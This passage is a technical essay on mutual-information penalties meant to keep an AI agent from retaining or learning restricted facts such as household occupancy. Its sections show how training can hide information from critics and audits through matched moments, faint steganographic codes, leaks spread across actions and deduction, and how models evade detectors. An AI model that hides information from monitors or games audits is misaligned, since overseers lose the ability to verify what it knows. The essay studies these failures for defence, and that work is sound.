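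### Noise that grows with the information

Song and Ermon's result about variance concerns the average of e^T over shuffled pairs, which both MINE and NWJ use. They proved that with a perfect critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true information in nats. For MINE, the same limit holds as n becomes large.

The 20-bit alarm code shows why. If the agent has memorised the code, a perfect critic gives e^T a value of about a million when the state and the code match, and 0 when they don't. A shuffled pair matches about one time in a million, so the true average of e^T over shuffled pairs is 1. In a batch of 128 shuffled pairs, the average is nearly always 0, and the NWJ estimate is then 14.9 nats, which is one nat too high. About once in 8,192 batches, the average is 8,192 and the estimate is about −8,177 nats.

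| True information, nats | Smallest standard deviation with 128 shuffled pairs | Shuffled pairs needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 0.368 (thermostat) | 0.06 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 13 | 2.2 million |
| 13.9 (alarm code) | 91 | 105 million |

Song and Ermon's self-consistency tests, which used handwritten digits and small photographs, also gave different results for large and small amounts of information. In the simplest test, one variable was an image and the other was its top few rows. The critic-based estimators correctly gave zero when there were no rows, and their estimates did not fall as the number of rows increased. The data-processing test paired two copies of an image with a longer and a shorter strip from it. The shorter strip adds no information, so the estimate should be the same as for one copy and the longer strip, but MINE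 did badly on the digits.

The additivity test used two independent images and the top rows of both, which should double the estimate for one image. The critic-based estimates fell far short of doubling unless the strips were very thin, and they hardly rose at all when the strips had many rows. An agent that had learned two large secrets might therefore incur about the same penalty as one that had learned only one. The estimate from a method that modelled the full distributions doubled almost perfectly, but this method failed when the true information was zero or small, which is when a penalty most needs to be accurate.

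### Showing that nothing is left

If the penalty works, the agent has little information about F, and the noise in the estimate is manageable. At 0.01 nats, with 10,000 shuffled pairs, the minimum standard deviation is 0.001. But this figure assumes a perfect critic, and a critic that has missed a dependence can give estimates that vary just as little.

To certify that m and F are nearly independent, designers have to rule out even very rare dependences between them. Suppose the agent's state holds nothing about F in most houses, but holds everything about it in one house in a million. A sample of a million houses has a 37% chance of including no such house. The average leak is at most a millionth of a bit if F is whether the house is occupied, but 8 bits if F is a megabyte of video from the living room. Without a limit on how much information F can contain, no number of samples gives an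 upper bound on the leak.

A dependence can also escape notice when F is a single bit and the leak occurs in every house. Suppose part of the state is a 64-bit floating-point number between 1 and 2, which has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ possible values. A coin toss decides whether each value means "occupied" or "empty", and the encoder picks a random value whose meaning matches the house's occupancy. Anyone with the list of meanings can read occupancy exactly, so the state holds one full bit.

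If designers without the list collect a million samples, the chance that any value appears twice is about 1 in 9,000. If no value repeats, each is equally likely to mean occupied or empty, whatever the other values mean, so the samples look the same as if the number and occupancy were unrelated. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the leak only about 5% of the time, averaged over all possible lists. No network could store such a list, but a cipher with a short key has much the same effect. Someone who tried every key could then detect the leak from a few hundred samples, but trying them all would take far too much computation.

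Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, proved a general result of this kind for continuous variables. They measure dependence by the squared distance between the joint density and the density the variables would have if they were independent. For any valid test, any number of samples and any sufficiently small amount of dependence, some distribution has that much dependence but the test detects it hardly more often than it raises false alarms. The dependence lies in one of infinitely many wave-like patterns, and the test cannot cover them all. A test designed for the right pattern would need only a modest number of samples, but the tester does not know which pattern that is.

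Berrett and colleagues therefore assume that the dependence is smooth, which limits the number of patterns to check. Designers can enforce a similar smoothness by adding known noise to the state. In the floating-point example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would make the list of meanings useless, because nobody could tell which value the encoder had chosen.

If F and m each have a limited number of possible values, designers can work out how many samples they need. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, studied how many samples it takes to distinguish zero information from at least ε. In between, they accept either answer, which suits a designer who wants to show only that the leak is below ε. If the larger set has a values and the smaller has c, the number of samples is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the smaller of

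a^(3/4) c^(1/4)/ε and a^(2/3) c^(1/3)/ε^(4/3).

For occupancy and a state with a million possible values, an ε of 0.01 requires about 4 million samples. If the state instead consists of 300 numbers, each recorded only as high or low, the formula gives about 10⁶³ samples. Seyfried and colleagues proved that no test can use substantially fewer samples without further assumptions.

### Testing what one more observation adds

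An acquisition penalty is harder to check because it measures what an observation reveals about F beyond what the history already reveals. To show that I(F;o | history) is zero, designers must show that F and the observation are independent given the history.

Suppose the history contains an exact temperature and the next observation shows whether anybody is at home. If the temperature's twelfth decimal place already encodes occupancy, the observation adds no information about occupancy and the penalty should be zero. If that digit is random, the observation adds up to one bit. The samples look the same in both cases until the designers check for that particular code, and they cannot check for every possible code because it could be in any decimal place and take any form.

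In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) considered tests that raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which two variables are conditionally independent. They proved that such a test also raises the alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the variables are conditionally dependent, so it is no better than chance at finding a leak. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls conditionally independent distributions that look like dependent ones "blind spots".

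Some tests for ordinary independence, by contrast, control false alarms at every sample size and eventually detect any fixed dependence. More data therefore always help, although designers cannot know in advance how much they will need.

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee: for each distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually settles at or below 5% as the sample grows. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that even under this weaker requirement, no test of conditional independence eventually detects every dependence. Two earlier papers had claimed results that implied such a test, but their proofs were wrong. Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects every dependence above a chosen strength, without assuming smoothness. This is closer to what a penalty needs, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited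 data. At any particular sample size, the false-alarm rate can still be far above 5% for some distributions.

One way around these results, if the history has a limited number of possible values, is to group the samples by history and test each group separately. For a yes-or-no observation, a million possible histories and an ε of 0.01, the formula from Seyfried and colleagues gives a sufficient sample size of about 25 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A history that includes even one camera image has far more than a million possible values.

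If the designers instead know the correct probabilities of F given each history, perhaps because they wrote the simulator, they can draw replacement values of F from those probabilities and check whether the real values match the observations better than the replacements do. Sutherland notes that such tests control false alarms at every sample size and eventually detect any fixed dependence. But as with the scoring critics, knowing these probabilities already means having the correct belief about F.

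### How well current estimators work

These theorems concern worst cases, and estimators often do much better on data with a simple structure. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information through only 10 hidden dimensions. Random networks with fixed weights had mixed these hidden dimensions into the 500. Critic-based estimators recovered close to 4 bits from 256 samples.

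The estimates were much worse when Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over more hidden dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the estimators detected only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, each dimension carried about 0.008 bits, and the estimates remained far below 4 bits. For a simplified Gaussian model, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any information is roughly proportional to the square of the number of hidden dimensions and inversely proportional to the amount of information. So if a penalty reduces a leak tenfold, designers need about ten times as many samples to detect what remains.

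They also supply a way to tell when an estimate is unreliable:

1. Train the critic while tracking its estimate on held-out data. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
2. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part.
3. Increase the number of dimensions the critic uses until the estimate stops rising.
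4. If the estimates change in a straight line as the parts get smaller, extend the line to an unlimited amount of data and report the result with an error range. Otherwise, report a failure.

On noisy images of handwritten digits that shared only the identity of the digit, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against a true value of about 3.3. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that if the critic is too limited or its training is unstable, the estimate can be wrong even when the line looks straight. For example, a linear critic applied to the smart lock's two files would estimate zero at every sample size. The researchers also report that their procedure never significantly overestimated the information, and they regard modest underestimation as a minor concern. That is reasonable in science, where an overestimate may be a false discovery, but an underestimate is the more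 serious error for designers who penalise a leak.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares critics with two other kinds of estimator. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the information from distances between samples and need no training. Diffusion-based methods add increasing amounts of noise to the data and train a network to point from each noisy example towards likelier data. To apply a diffusion-based method to the agent, designers would add noise to m and run the network with and without access to F. If F contains no information about m, the two outputs should match. The estimate is half the squared difference between them, averaged over examples and added up over the noise levels.

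The benchmark included synthetic distributions with up to 10 nats of information and images whose shared information the experimenters controlled. In one test, pairs of photographs shared only their category, and an image classifier had compressed each photograph to 16 numbers. The errors, in nats, were:

| Estimator | Type | Error when the truth is 0 | Error when the truth is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
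| KSG | Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| MINE | Critic | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | Critic | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | Diffusion | 4.06 | 6.50 |

WKL's error equalled the true value at every level tested, as it would if the method always returned zero. Such a method would also score perfectly on independent data, so a perfect score there is weak evidence that an estimator can confirm independence.

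MINDE-C, by contrast, tends to estimate a small leak when m and F are independent. In that case, any difference between the network's outputs with and without F is error, and squaring it makes it positive. Overestimating is the safer error for a penalty, but the estimate is still not an upper bound. If the network's output did not depend on F, the estimate would be zero regardless of the true mutual information.

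Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner". In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate and needed the least compute, but they were too slow for most of the image tests. Critics worked well on compressed photographs but failed completely on the raw pixels. Diffusion-based methods worked best when the mutual information was high, but they needed the most samples. On one Gaussian test where the true value was 128 nats, MINDE-C estimated about 100. When the experimenters reshaped each variable separately, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, it estimated only about 50.

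In one test, Foresti and colleagues found biased estimates for data with a rare-event structure, in which one uninformative outcome occurs most of the time and the others reveal much more. They explain that estimators typically fail to learn the most variable parts of a distribution. An agent that usually learns nothing about F and occasionally learns all of it would produce such data.

Both benchmarks measure accuracy on distributions that the experimenters chose in advance, but under a retention penalty the distribution of m changes as the encoder trains. Abdelaleem and colleagues constructed the case in which 4 bits spread over 500 dimensions nearly escaped detection. An encoder trained against the same estimator could learn a similar arrangement because doing so reduces the penalty.

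## How training exploits the gap between estimated and true information

Suppose the designers penalise an agent using a critic's estimate, L, of the information that its internal state m carries about F. If I is the true information, then

L = I − gap,

where the gap is the amount the critic misses, such as the KL term that the Barber–Agakov bound drops. The gap depends on the encoder just as I does, so training can change either one.

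### Two ways to lower the penalty

Training moves the encoder's weights in whichever direction improves the agent's objective. The penalty's contribution to that direction is

−λ∇L = −λ∇I + λ∇gap,

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. Removing 0.1 nats of information about F reduces the penalty by 0.1λ, and so does widening the gap by 0.1 nats. This requires no intention to deceive, and the agent need not represent the critic at all. Gradient descent only calculates how each weight affects the critic's estimate and adjusts the weights to lower it.

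The route training takes depends largely on what else the information is useful for. Suppose the energy agent gets a reward of 1 for heating the water when somebody is home or leaving it cold when nobody is, and 0 otherwise. The house is occupied half the time, and λ is 1 per nat.

| What the encoder does with occupancy | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it where the critic can read it | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
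| Discards it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stores it in a form the critic misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hiding occupancy is better than discarding it unless hiding loses more than 0.5 units elsewhere. Raising λ does not change this, because neither option incurs a penalty. Training would not favour hiding if occupancy were useless to the agent, because discarding it would then lose nothing. But F is usually useful to a curious agent, which can earn reward for learning it directly or for using it as a clue to G.

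Elazar and Goldberg compared the balanced tweets with a set in which race was correlated with positive and negative emojis, so that race helped with the main task. After the model was trained against the standard adversary, a new classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy on the correlated tweets and 56.0% on the balanced ones. That difference is weak evidence of an incentive to hide race from the adversary, because race was also easier to recover from the correlated tweets without any adversary (73.5% against 64.5%). When they widened the adversary to 8,000 units, the difference grew, with 68.7% accuracy on the correlated tweets and 57.1% on the balanced ones. An incentive to hide would explain this, although with one figure per setting some of the difference may be chance.

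### A state that a Gaussian critic cannot read

A Gaussian critic fits one bell curve to the states recorded when F = 0 and another to those recorded when F = 1. It predicts F by comparing the heights of the two curves at the agent's current state.

Let F be 1 when somebody is at home. Suppose that when F = 0, the state is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When F = 1, the state is equally likely to be close to +1 or −1, with a small spread around each. The two peaks are very slightly inside ±1, so the variance is again exactly 1. The critic therefore fits the same curve to both sets of states, gives both values of F a probability of one half, and estimates zero information.

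If the spread around each peak is 0.01, however, a very simple rule recovers occupancy. Guess that somebody is at home if the state is within 0.03 of +1 or −1, and that nobody is otherwise. This guess is right about 98% of the time. The narrower the peaks, the more information the state carries:

| Spread around each peak | Gaussian critic's estimate, bits | True information, bits |
|---|---|---|
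| 0.1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 |

Training could reach such a state without any search for a secret code. The critic's estimate depends on only four numbers, the mean and variance of the state for each value of F. While the means or variances differ between the two values of F, the penalty pushes them together. Once they match, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. If the task reward favours telling the two cases apart, training can then narrow the peaks without opposition from the penalty.

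Linear critics, which failed on the smart lock's two files, miss even more. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a representation hides a two-valued attribute from every linear predictor exactly when the representation's average is the same for both values of the attribute. Averages that match in the fitting data may also differ in new data.

Adding features to the critic helps, but the encoder can adapt to those too. A critic that also used the fourth power of the state would detect the two peaks, because the average fourth power is 3 for the standard Gaussian and about 1 for the peaks. Training could then match that average as well. Each added feature gives the encoder only one more average to match, and two distributions can match on many such averages and still differ.

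### Cundy and Ermon's particle

A similar failure appeared in an experiment by Cundy and Ermon. Their agent pushed a particle up, down, left or right on a plane at each step, while random forces also moved it. The reward fell with the square of the particle's distance from the centre. One of the two coordinates, u, was sensitive, and the penalty applied to what each action revealed about the current value of u.

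The critic was a neural network that took the action and returned the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for u. Cundy and Ermon updated it at every iteration of training. They also fitted a Gaussian to the overall distribution of u at each step, to predict u without the action.

With the penalty, the agent let the particle wander much further in the sensitive direction and earned less reward. The Gaussian critic's estimate fell to zero. Cundy and Ermon then applied a kernel density estimate, which builds a distribution by smoothing the recorded points, without assuming a bell curve. By this measure, the information began to rise at later steps, as the distribution of u became less Gaussian.

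The formula for the estimate explains how this could happen. Let σ² be the variance of u at a given step over all runs, and σₐ² its variance in the runs where the agent takes action a. With the best-fitting Gaussians, the estimate is

½ E[log(σ²/σₐ²)].

This is zero exactly when u has the same mean and variance whichever action the agent takes. The critic therefore cannot detect any difference in the shape of u's distribution, as with the two peaks.

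A kernel density estimate also has errors, so the experiment does not establish exactly how much information leaked. It also does not establish that training reduced the penalty by making u less Gaussian, because the odd shape could have been a side effect of letting the particle drift. In either case, designers who looked only at the training score would have concluded that the actions revealed nothing. Cundy and Ermon suggest replacing the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent much more complicated distributions. That change would probably prevent this particular error.

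### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

An earlier example comes from image translation. CycleGAN contains one network that turns aerial photographs into street maps and another that turns the maps back into photographs. Critics called discriminators push the outputs to look like real maps and photographs. Another loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one recovered from the map. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map does not contain enough detail to recover the original.

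Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. It reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey in the intermediate map. The first network had stored the missing detail in faint variations between the map's pixels. Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or saving it as a JPEG, disrupted the recovered photograph almost completely.

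The second network had also adapted to the code, and as training went on, a weaker signal was enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. An agent's encoder trains together with the policy that reads its output, so the policy could also learn to use a faint signal.

CycleGAN is an imperfect parallel to a mutual-information penalty because its discriminators judged whether a map looked real and were not trained to look for traces of the photograph. The result shows that ordinary gradient descent can find a hidden code when one is useful, but it is weaker evidence that such a code could escape a critic trained to find it. Language models trained against detectors of their internal states have also learned to evade those detectors.

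### Where the gap comes from

The Gaussian critic fails on the two-peaked state because it lacks capacity, and no amount of training would fix this. Critics with plenty of capacity can miss information for other reasons.

A critic can lag behind the encoder, as in the example where the encoder kept swapping signs. *Variational Secret Common Randomness Extraction* (Li, Andrei and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a system where two devices agree on a secret key and a third network tries to predict the key from what an eavesdropper receives. When that network lags, a lower estimate of the leak may not mean a smaller leak.

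If the critic is exactly right about the current encoder, the gap is zero, its minimum. A very small change to the encoder therefore barely affects the gap, and almost all of the fall in the estimate is a real loss of information. After a larger change, a fall in the estimate is a less reliable sign of lost information. Suppose m records occupancy with an error rate of 10%, and the critic has learned the correct probabilities. The encoder then changes its error rate while the critic stays the same.

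| New error rate | Old critic's estimate, nats | True information, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 15% | 0.258 | 0.270 |
| 30% | −0.071 | 0.082 |
| 50% | −0.511 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.390 | 0.368 |

For the step from 10% to 15%, nearly nine tenths of the fall in the estimate reflects a real loss of information. For the jump to 90%, no information is lost, because reversing the record recovers occupancy as well as before. The jump still reduces the penalty far more than real ignorance of occupancy would.

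The critic's estimates can also be wrong because the agent generates its training data. The critic learns from situations that earlier versions of the agent encountered, and when the agent's behaviour changes, the agent reaches situations missing from that data. Curiosity makes this worse, because it rewards the agent for going where its own world model is uncertain, and the critic probably has few examples from there either. If the energy agent discovers that it can listen to a baby monitor, a critic trained without baby monitor data may still put the probability that the family is at home at 50%. The agent then incurs no penalty for learning that they are home until the designers retrain the critic. After deployment, the designers may have no true values of F to retrain it with.

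Rare cases in the training data cause a milder version of the same problem. Elazar and Goldberg repeated their experiment ten times and looked for tweets where at least nine of the ten new classifiers correctly predicted the author's race. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers were evenly split. They suggest this is likely because rare words received too few updates during training for the adversary to remove their association with race.

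The agent can also spread information over time. A critic that examines one action at a time measures only what each reveals, and a long sequence can reveal much more. Suppose each of the agent's actions matches occupancy 55% of the time, with independent errors. A single action carries 0.005 nats, which would satisfy a limit of 0.01 nats per action. But an observer who guesses whether anybody is home from the majority of 100 actions will be right roughly 84% of the time.

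Designers can give the critic the whole sequence, but a sequence has far more possible values than a single state, so the critic needs more data and its capacity is more likely to be too small.

### Stronger, fresher and more numerous critics

A stronger critic can detect leaks that a weaker one misses, and even a small neural network would learn to read the two-peaked state. In simple enough settings, the adversarial approach works as intended. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017) tested it on a binary model and a mixture of Gaussians, two cases where theory gives the best possible privacy mechanism, and the learned mechanisms matched it.

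*Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (2026) gives the adversary at least as much capacity as the encoder and makes the much more general claim that this "guarantees" that any information the adversary fails to find is absent. This does not follow, because capacity determines which functions a network can represent, but training may not find the right one, as happened with Elazar and Goldberg's adversary. A strong cipher would also hide information from a critic of any realistic size, but gradient descent would be unlikely to discover one, so imperfect training matters more in practice.

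Stronger protection also tends to remove more useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that nonlinear predictors can still recover an attribute after existing methods try to remove it from a representation. Their method removes the attribute gradually, which lets them track how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable models, which kept different attributes better separated. The trade-off may therefore become less severe as models improve.

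Frequent retraining of the critic addresses lag. The best recent case for it is *RoboShape* (Baser, Sozen and colleagues, 2026), which compressed a robot's three-dimensional scans of indoor spaces while trying to preserve information about the furniture and remove information about the type of room. It trained MINE-style critics for several rounds before each update to the encoder. Over 20 passes through the data, the estimated information about the room type fell steadily from 0.247 to 0.123 nats, while the estimated information about the furniture rose from 0.293 to 0.535 nats.

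They then trained separate classifiers and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). AUROC for the type of room fell from 0.9998 on the original data to 0.607 on the compressed data, while for furniture it fell only from 0.990 to 0.978. The method removed much of the information about the room that these classifiers could use, but some remained.

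The classifiers may have been a weaker test than the critic used in training. If their scores followed bell curves and the two classes were equally common, an AUROC of 0.607 would correspond to about 0.02 nats, well below the critic's final estimate of 0.123. The critic and the classifiers may also have used different room labels, which would make the figures hard to compare. Baser and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because they think it does not measure how much sensitive information remains. Their own estimate has much the same limitation because the critic that produces it can miss information.

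Resetting the critic at regular intervals is meant to stop the encoder from adapting to an old one. Elazar and Goldberg tried periodically resetting their adversary's weights and found no improvement over their other methods. The gradients from a newly reset critic give the encoder little useful guidance until the critic has trained for a while. A reset therefore makes sense only if the designers hold the encoder fixed long enough for the new critic to learn.

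Several critics together can cover more blind spots if their blind spots differ. Ten Gaussian critics with different starting weights would all estimate zero for the two-peaked state. Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries differed only in their starting weights, and the results were erratic. On the tweets where race was correlated with the emojis, five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 60.6% to 58.6%, but two adversaries raised it to 70.8%.

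An ensemble would be better if its critics had different architectures and different views of the agent's history. The penalty and the final report on an agent should both use the highest confirmed estimate instead of the average. If one critic out of ten estimates 0.6 nats and the others estimate zero, the average is 0.06, and training pushes the encoder a tenth as hard to remove the leak.

### Audits that training never uses

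Cundy and Ermon's kernel density estimate was useful because it made different assumptions from the Gaussian critic and the policy had not been trained against it. A held-out estimator like this can expose a leak that the training critic misses. If it finds no leak, that is reassuring only to the extent that it would have detected the kinds of leak that training tends to produce. Even a perfect estimate would not detect loopholes in the exact penalty, such as emptying the house.

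The audit loses its value if training uses the result. Suppose the designers train 100 agents against an ordinary critic, without using the audit. Ten discard occupancy, 88 retain it in a form the audit detects, and two retain it in a form the audit misses. Twelve agents therefore pass, and passing raises the probability that an agent has discarded occupancy from 10% to 83%.

Now suppose the designers add the audit's estimate to the penalty and train until all 100 agents pass. Some agents will have discarded occupancy, and others will have learned to store it in a form the audit misses. Every score will look better than before, but the designers can no longer use the audit to tell which agents discarded occupancy, or how many did.

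Choosing the agent with the best audit score has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose 20 agents each retain 0.1 nats of information, and the audit's random error has a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.044 nats, less than half the true amount. Repeating the audit on new samples would correct this error, but it would not help if the chosen agent scored well because it stores F in a form the audit misses. Kumar and Garrabrant had the same worry about engineers who debug a system until its designs look good.

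Designers can still act on a failed audit. A single pass-or-fail result gives them at most one bit of information, while a gradient adjusts every weight in the agent at every step. An audit therefore stays far more reliable when designers use it occasionally to decide whether to deploy the agent than when they make it part of the penalty. Keeping several different estimators in reserve would help, as would no longer relying on each one once its results have shaped the agent. After a failure, removing a sensor that reveals the restricted variable is also safer than training the agent to lower its audit score, because the agent cannot hide information it never received.

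### Adding noise and reducing the incentive

Noise can destroy a code that no critic has detected. In the two-peaked example with a spread of 0.01, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state reduces the information from 0.91 bits to 0.57. With a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.004 bits remain, but that noise is as large as the variation in the state, so it also degrades permitted knowledge stored on the same scale.

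The encoder can respond to noise by making its signal larger or repeating it. The known-noise guarantee for a state of limited length accounts for both responses, but casually added noise comes with no such guarantee. The effect also depends on the kind of noise. Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN's code was very sensitive to noise that varied from pixel to pixel, but was hardly disturbed by smoother noise that changed neighbouring pixels together.

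During training, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added a little Gaussian noise to each translated image before the second network tried to recover the original, so that the networks could not rely on a faint code. They also tried adding a discriminator that received an original image and its reconstruction in random order and had to guess which was which. This is easier than an ordinary discriminator's task because both images have the same content.

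The comparison of methods used synthetic images of people, in which the system had to replace one actor with another performing the same action. Sensitivity to noise served as an indirect sign of a hidden code.

| Training method | Mean squared error of the translation | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With the guessing critic | 23.6 | 2.4 |

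Both defences made the translations more accurate and less sensitive to noise. The low sensitivity after training with noise is weaker evidence than it looks, because that training directly rewards resistance to noise, and a sturdier hidden code would also be resistant. As a separate check on street scenes, Bashkirova and colleagues removed faint variations from the translated image by replacing every colour with the nearest one that a genuine label map could contain, then tried to recover the original from the result. The network trained with the guessing critic relied more on the visible map than the ordinary network, but it still hid some information about road markings.

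They also reduced the reward for hiding information by giving less weight to recovering the more detailed images, whose details the simpler images could carry only in hidden form. The translations improved substantially. Designers could do something similar for the energy agent by making occupancy less useful. With a well-insulated tank that kept water hot cheaply all day, an agent that did not know whether anybody was at home might lose only 0.05 units of reward instead of 0.5. Hiding occupancy from the critic would then be worthwhile only if doing so reduced the agent's reward by less than 0.05 units.

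## Knowledge gained by reasoning instead of observation

Mutual information measures what a perfect reasoner could conclude from an observation, however long the reasoning took. Real agents have limited computing power, so the penalty can be large for an observation that the agent cannot interpret. The penalty can also be zero while the agent works out, by reasoning alone, something its designers did not want it to know.

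### An unreadable file and a free deduction

Suppose the smart lock encrypts its nightly record of whether anybody was at home, a single fair bit, and sends the agent a copy to store. The lock uses the manufacturer's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, but only the manufacturer has the private key needed to decrypt. The lock also mixes random digits into each record, so the agent cannot identify the record by encrypting both possibilities and checking which one matches.

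The public key mathematically determines the private key, but no feasible computer could work it out. An agent with unlimited time could derive the private key and read the record, so I(F;o | history) is 1 bit for an agent that already has the public key. The energy agent therefore incurs the full penalty for a file from which it can learn nothing. It would have a reason to refuse to store or forward any encrypted message about the residents, although encryption is meant to make doing so safe.

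Now suppose a technician leaves the private key where the agent can find it. The key adds no mutual information about last night's occupancy, because the encrypted record and the public key already determined it. The penalty is therefore 0 for both reading the key and decrypting the record.

Mathematical facts have zero entropy, so an agent that deduces one never incurs a penalty. Philosophers have long known the underlying problem, which arises if a belief is a set of possible worlds and information rules some of them out. A logical consequence of what the agent already knows is true in every remaining world, so learning it rules out nothing. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, objects that such consequences are often clearly informative, and proposes a psychological account of what an agent considers possible. The manufacturer's private key is such a consequence, as is the fact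 that 333 is not prime. If the agent found a way to compute the private key from the public one, it would incur no penalty.

This matters more now that AI systems can settle open mathematical problems. Suppose a model receives a single prompt stating a conjecture and proves it. The prompt contains no mutual information about whether the conjecture is true, so the acquisition penalty is zero, whatever the model works out.

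Mathematics is the extreme case because it needs no data. The energy agent, by contrast, cannot work out whether anybody is at home tonight by reasoning alone. When it collects evidence, an exact penalty covers everything it could deduce from that evidence. Human psychology is probably between these two cases. An agent needs some observations of people to understand them, but a better reasoner can deduce more from the same observations, or from what it learned before the penalty applied.

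A mismatch between the reward and the penalty can make this worse. AutoDiscovery, for example, rewards changes in a language model's belief. Analysing data the system already has can change that belief a great deal without adding any mutual information. If designers combined this reward with an ordinary mutual-information penalty, the system would earn reward for reasoning its way to conclusions about F and incur no further penalty.

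### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is looking. Let V be a set of predictors. Each predictor f receives an observation x, or nothing at all (written ∅), and gives a probability for each value of F. Define

H_V(F|X) = the lowest value of E[−log f[x](F)] over all f in V,

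H_V(F) = the lowest value of E[−log f[∅](F)] over all f in V,

I_V(X→F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|X).

The last quantity is the V-information from X to F, which is how much X helps the best predictor in V to predict F. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical F, with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

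Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output a distribution, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. An observer can then always ignore an observation, so V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and F are independent.

If the frequencies of F are known, V-information is the Barber–Agakov estimate that the best critic in V would give. The linear critic's estimate of zero for the smart lock's two files therefore equals their V-information for linear predictors. If the agent then computes the XOR of the two files and stores the result, a linear predictor can read occupancy from that bit, so V-information rises to 1 bit without any new observation.

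Reasoning alone cannot increase mutual information, because of the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a public-key cipher. The plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict, but decryption greatly increases how much of that information a language-processing program can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the inequality, because the computation makes existing information more usable without creating any.

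The table compares the two measures for the encrypted record. V is again the set of linear predictors, which can use everything the agent has stored as input.

| What happens | Mutual-information penalty, bits | Change in V-information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stores the encrypted record | 1 | about 0 |
| The agent finds the private key | 0 | about 0 |
| The agent decrypts the record and stores the result | 0 | about 1 |
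| The agent deletes the result but keeps the record and key | 0 | about −1 |

A penalty on the change in V-information therefore applies when the agent becomes able to use what it has. But the last row shows that this penalty has the same flaw as a penalty on the drop in entropy. The agent can decrypt the record, act on it, delete the result and recover the whole penalty. Designers could count only the increases, but the agent would then be penalized again each time it decrypted the same record.

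V-information also depends on direction. If a function h is easy to compute but hard to reverse, X may be very informative about h(X) while h(X) is almost useless for finding X. A retention penalty needs to measure how much the agent's internal state helps predict F. For a single observation, pointwise V-information measures how much the input helps predict the value that occurred. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

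Samples can give a two-sided guarantee for V-information, which they cannot give for mutual information in general. Suppose every log-probability is between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that with N samples and probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true V-information. R is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise. With a million samples, 99% confidence and predictors that never give a probability below 1%, the second term is 0.03 nats. For simple families R is small too, so designers can prove that linear predictors, for example, get very little out of the agent's state.

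The guarantee assumes that training finds the best predictor in V for the samples. This is feasible for linear predictors, but training a large network may stop at a worse one, and the estimate can then miss information that other networks in V could use. The critics that lagged behind their encoders missed information for much the same reason.

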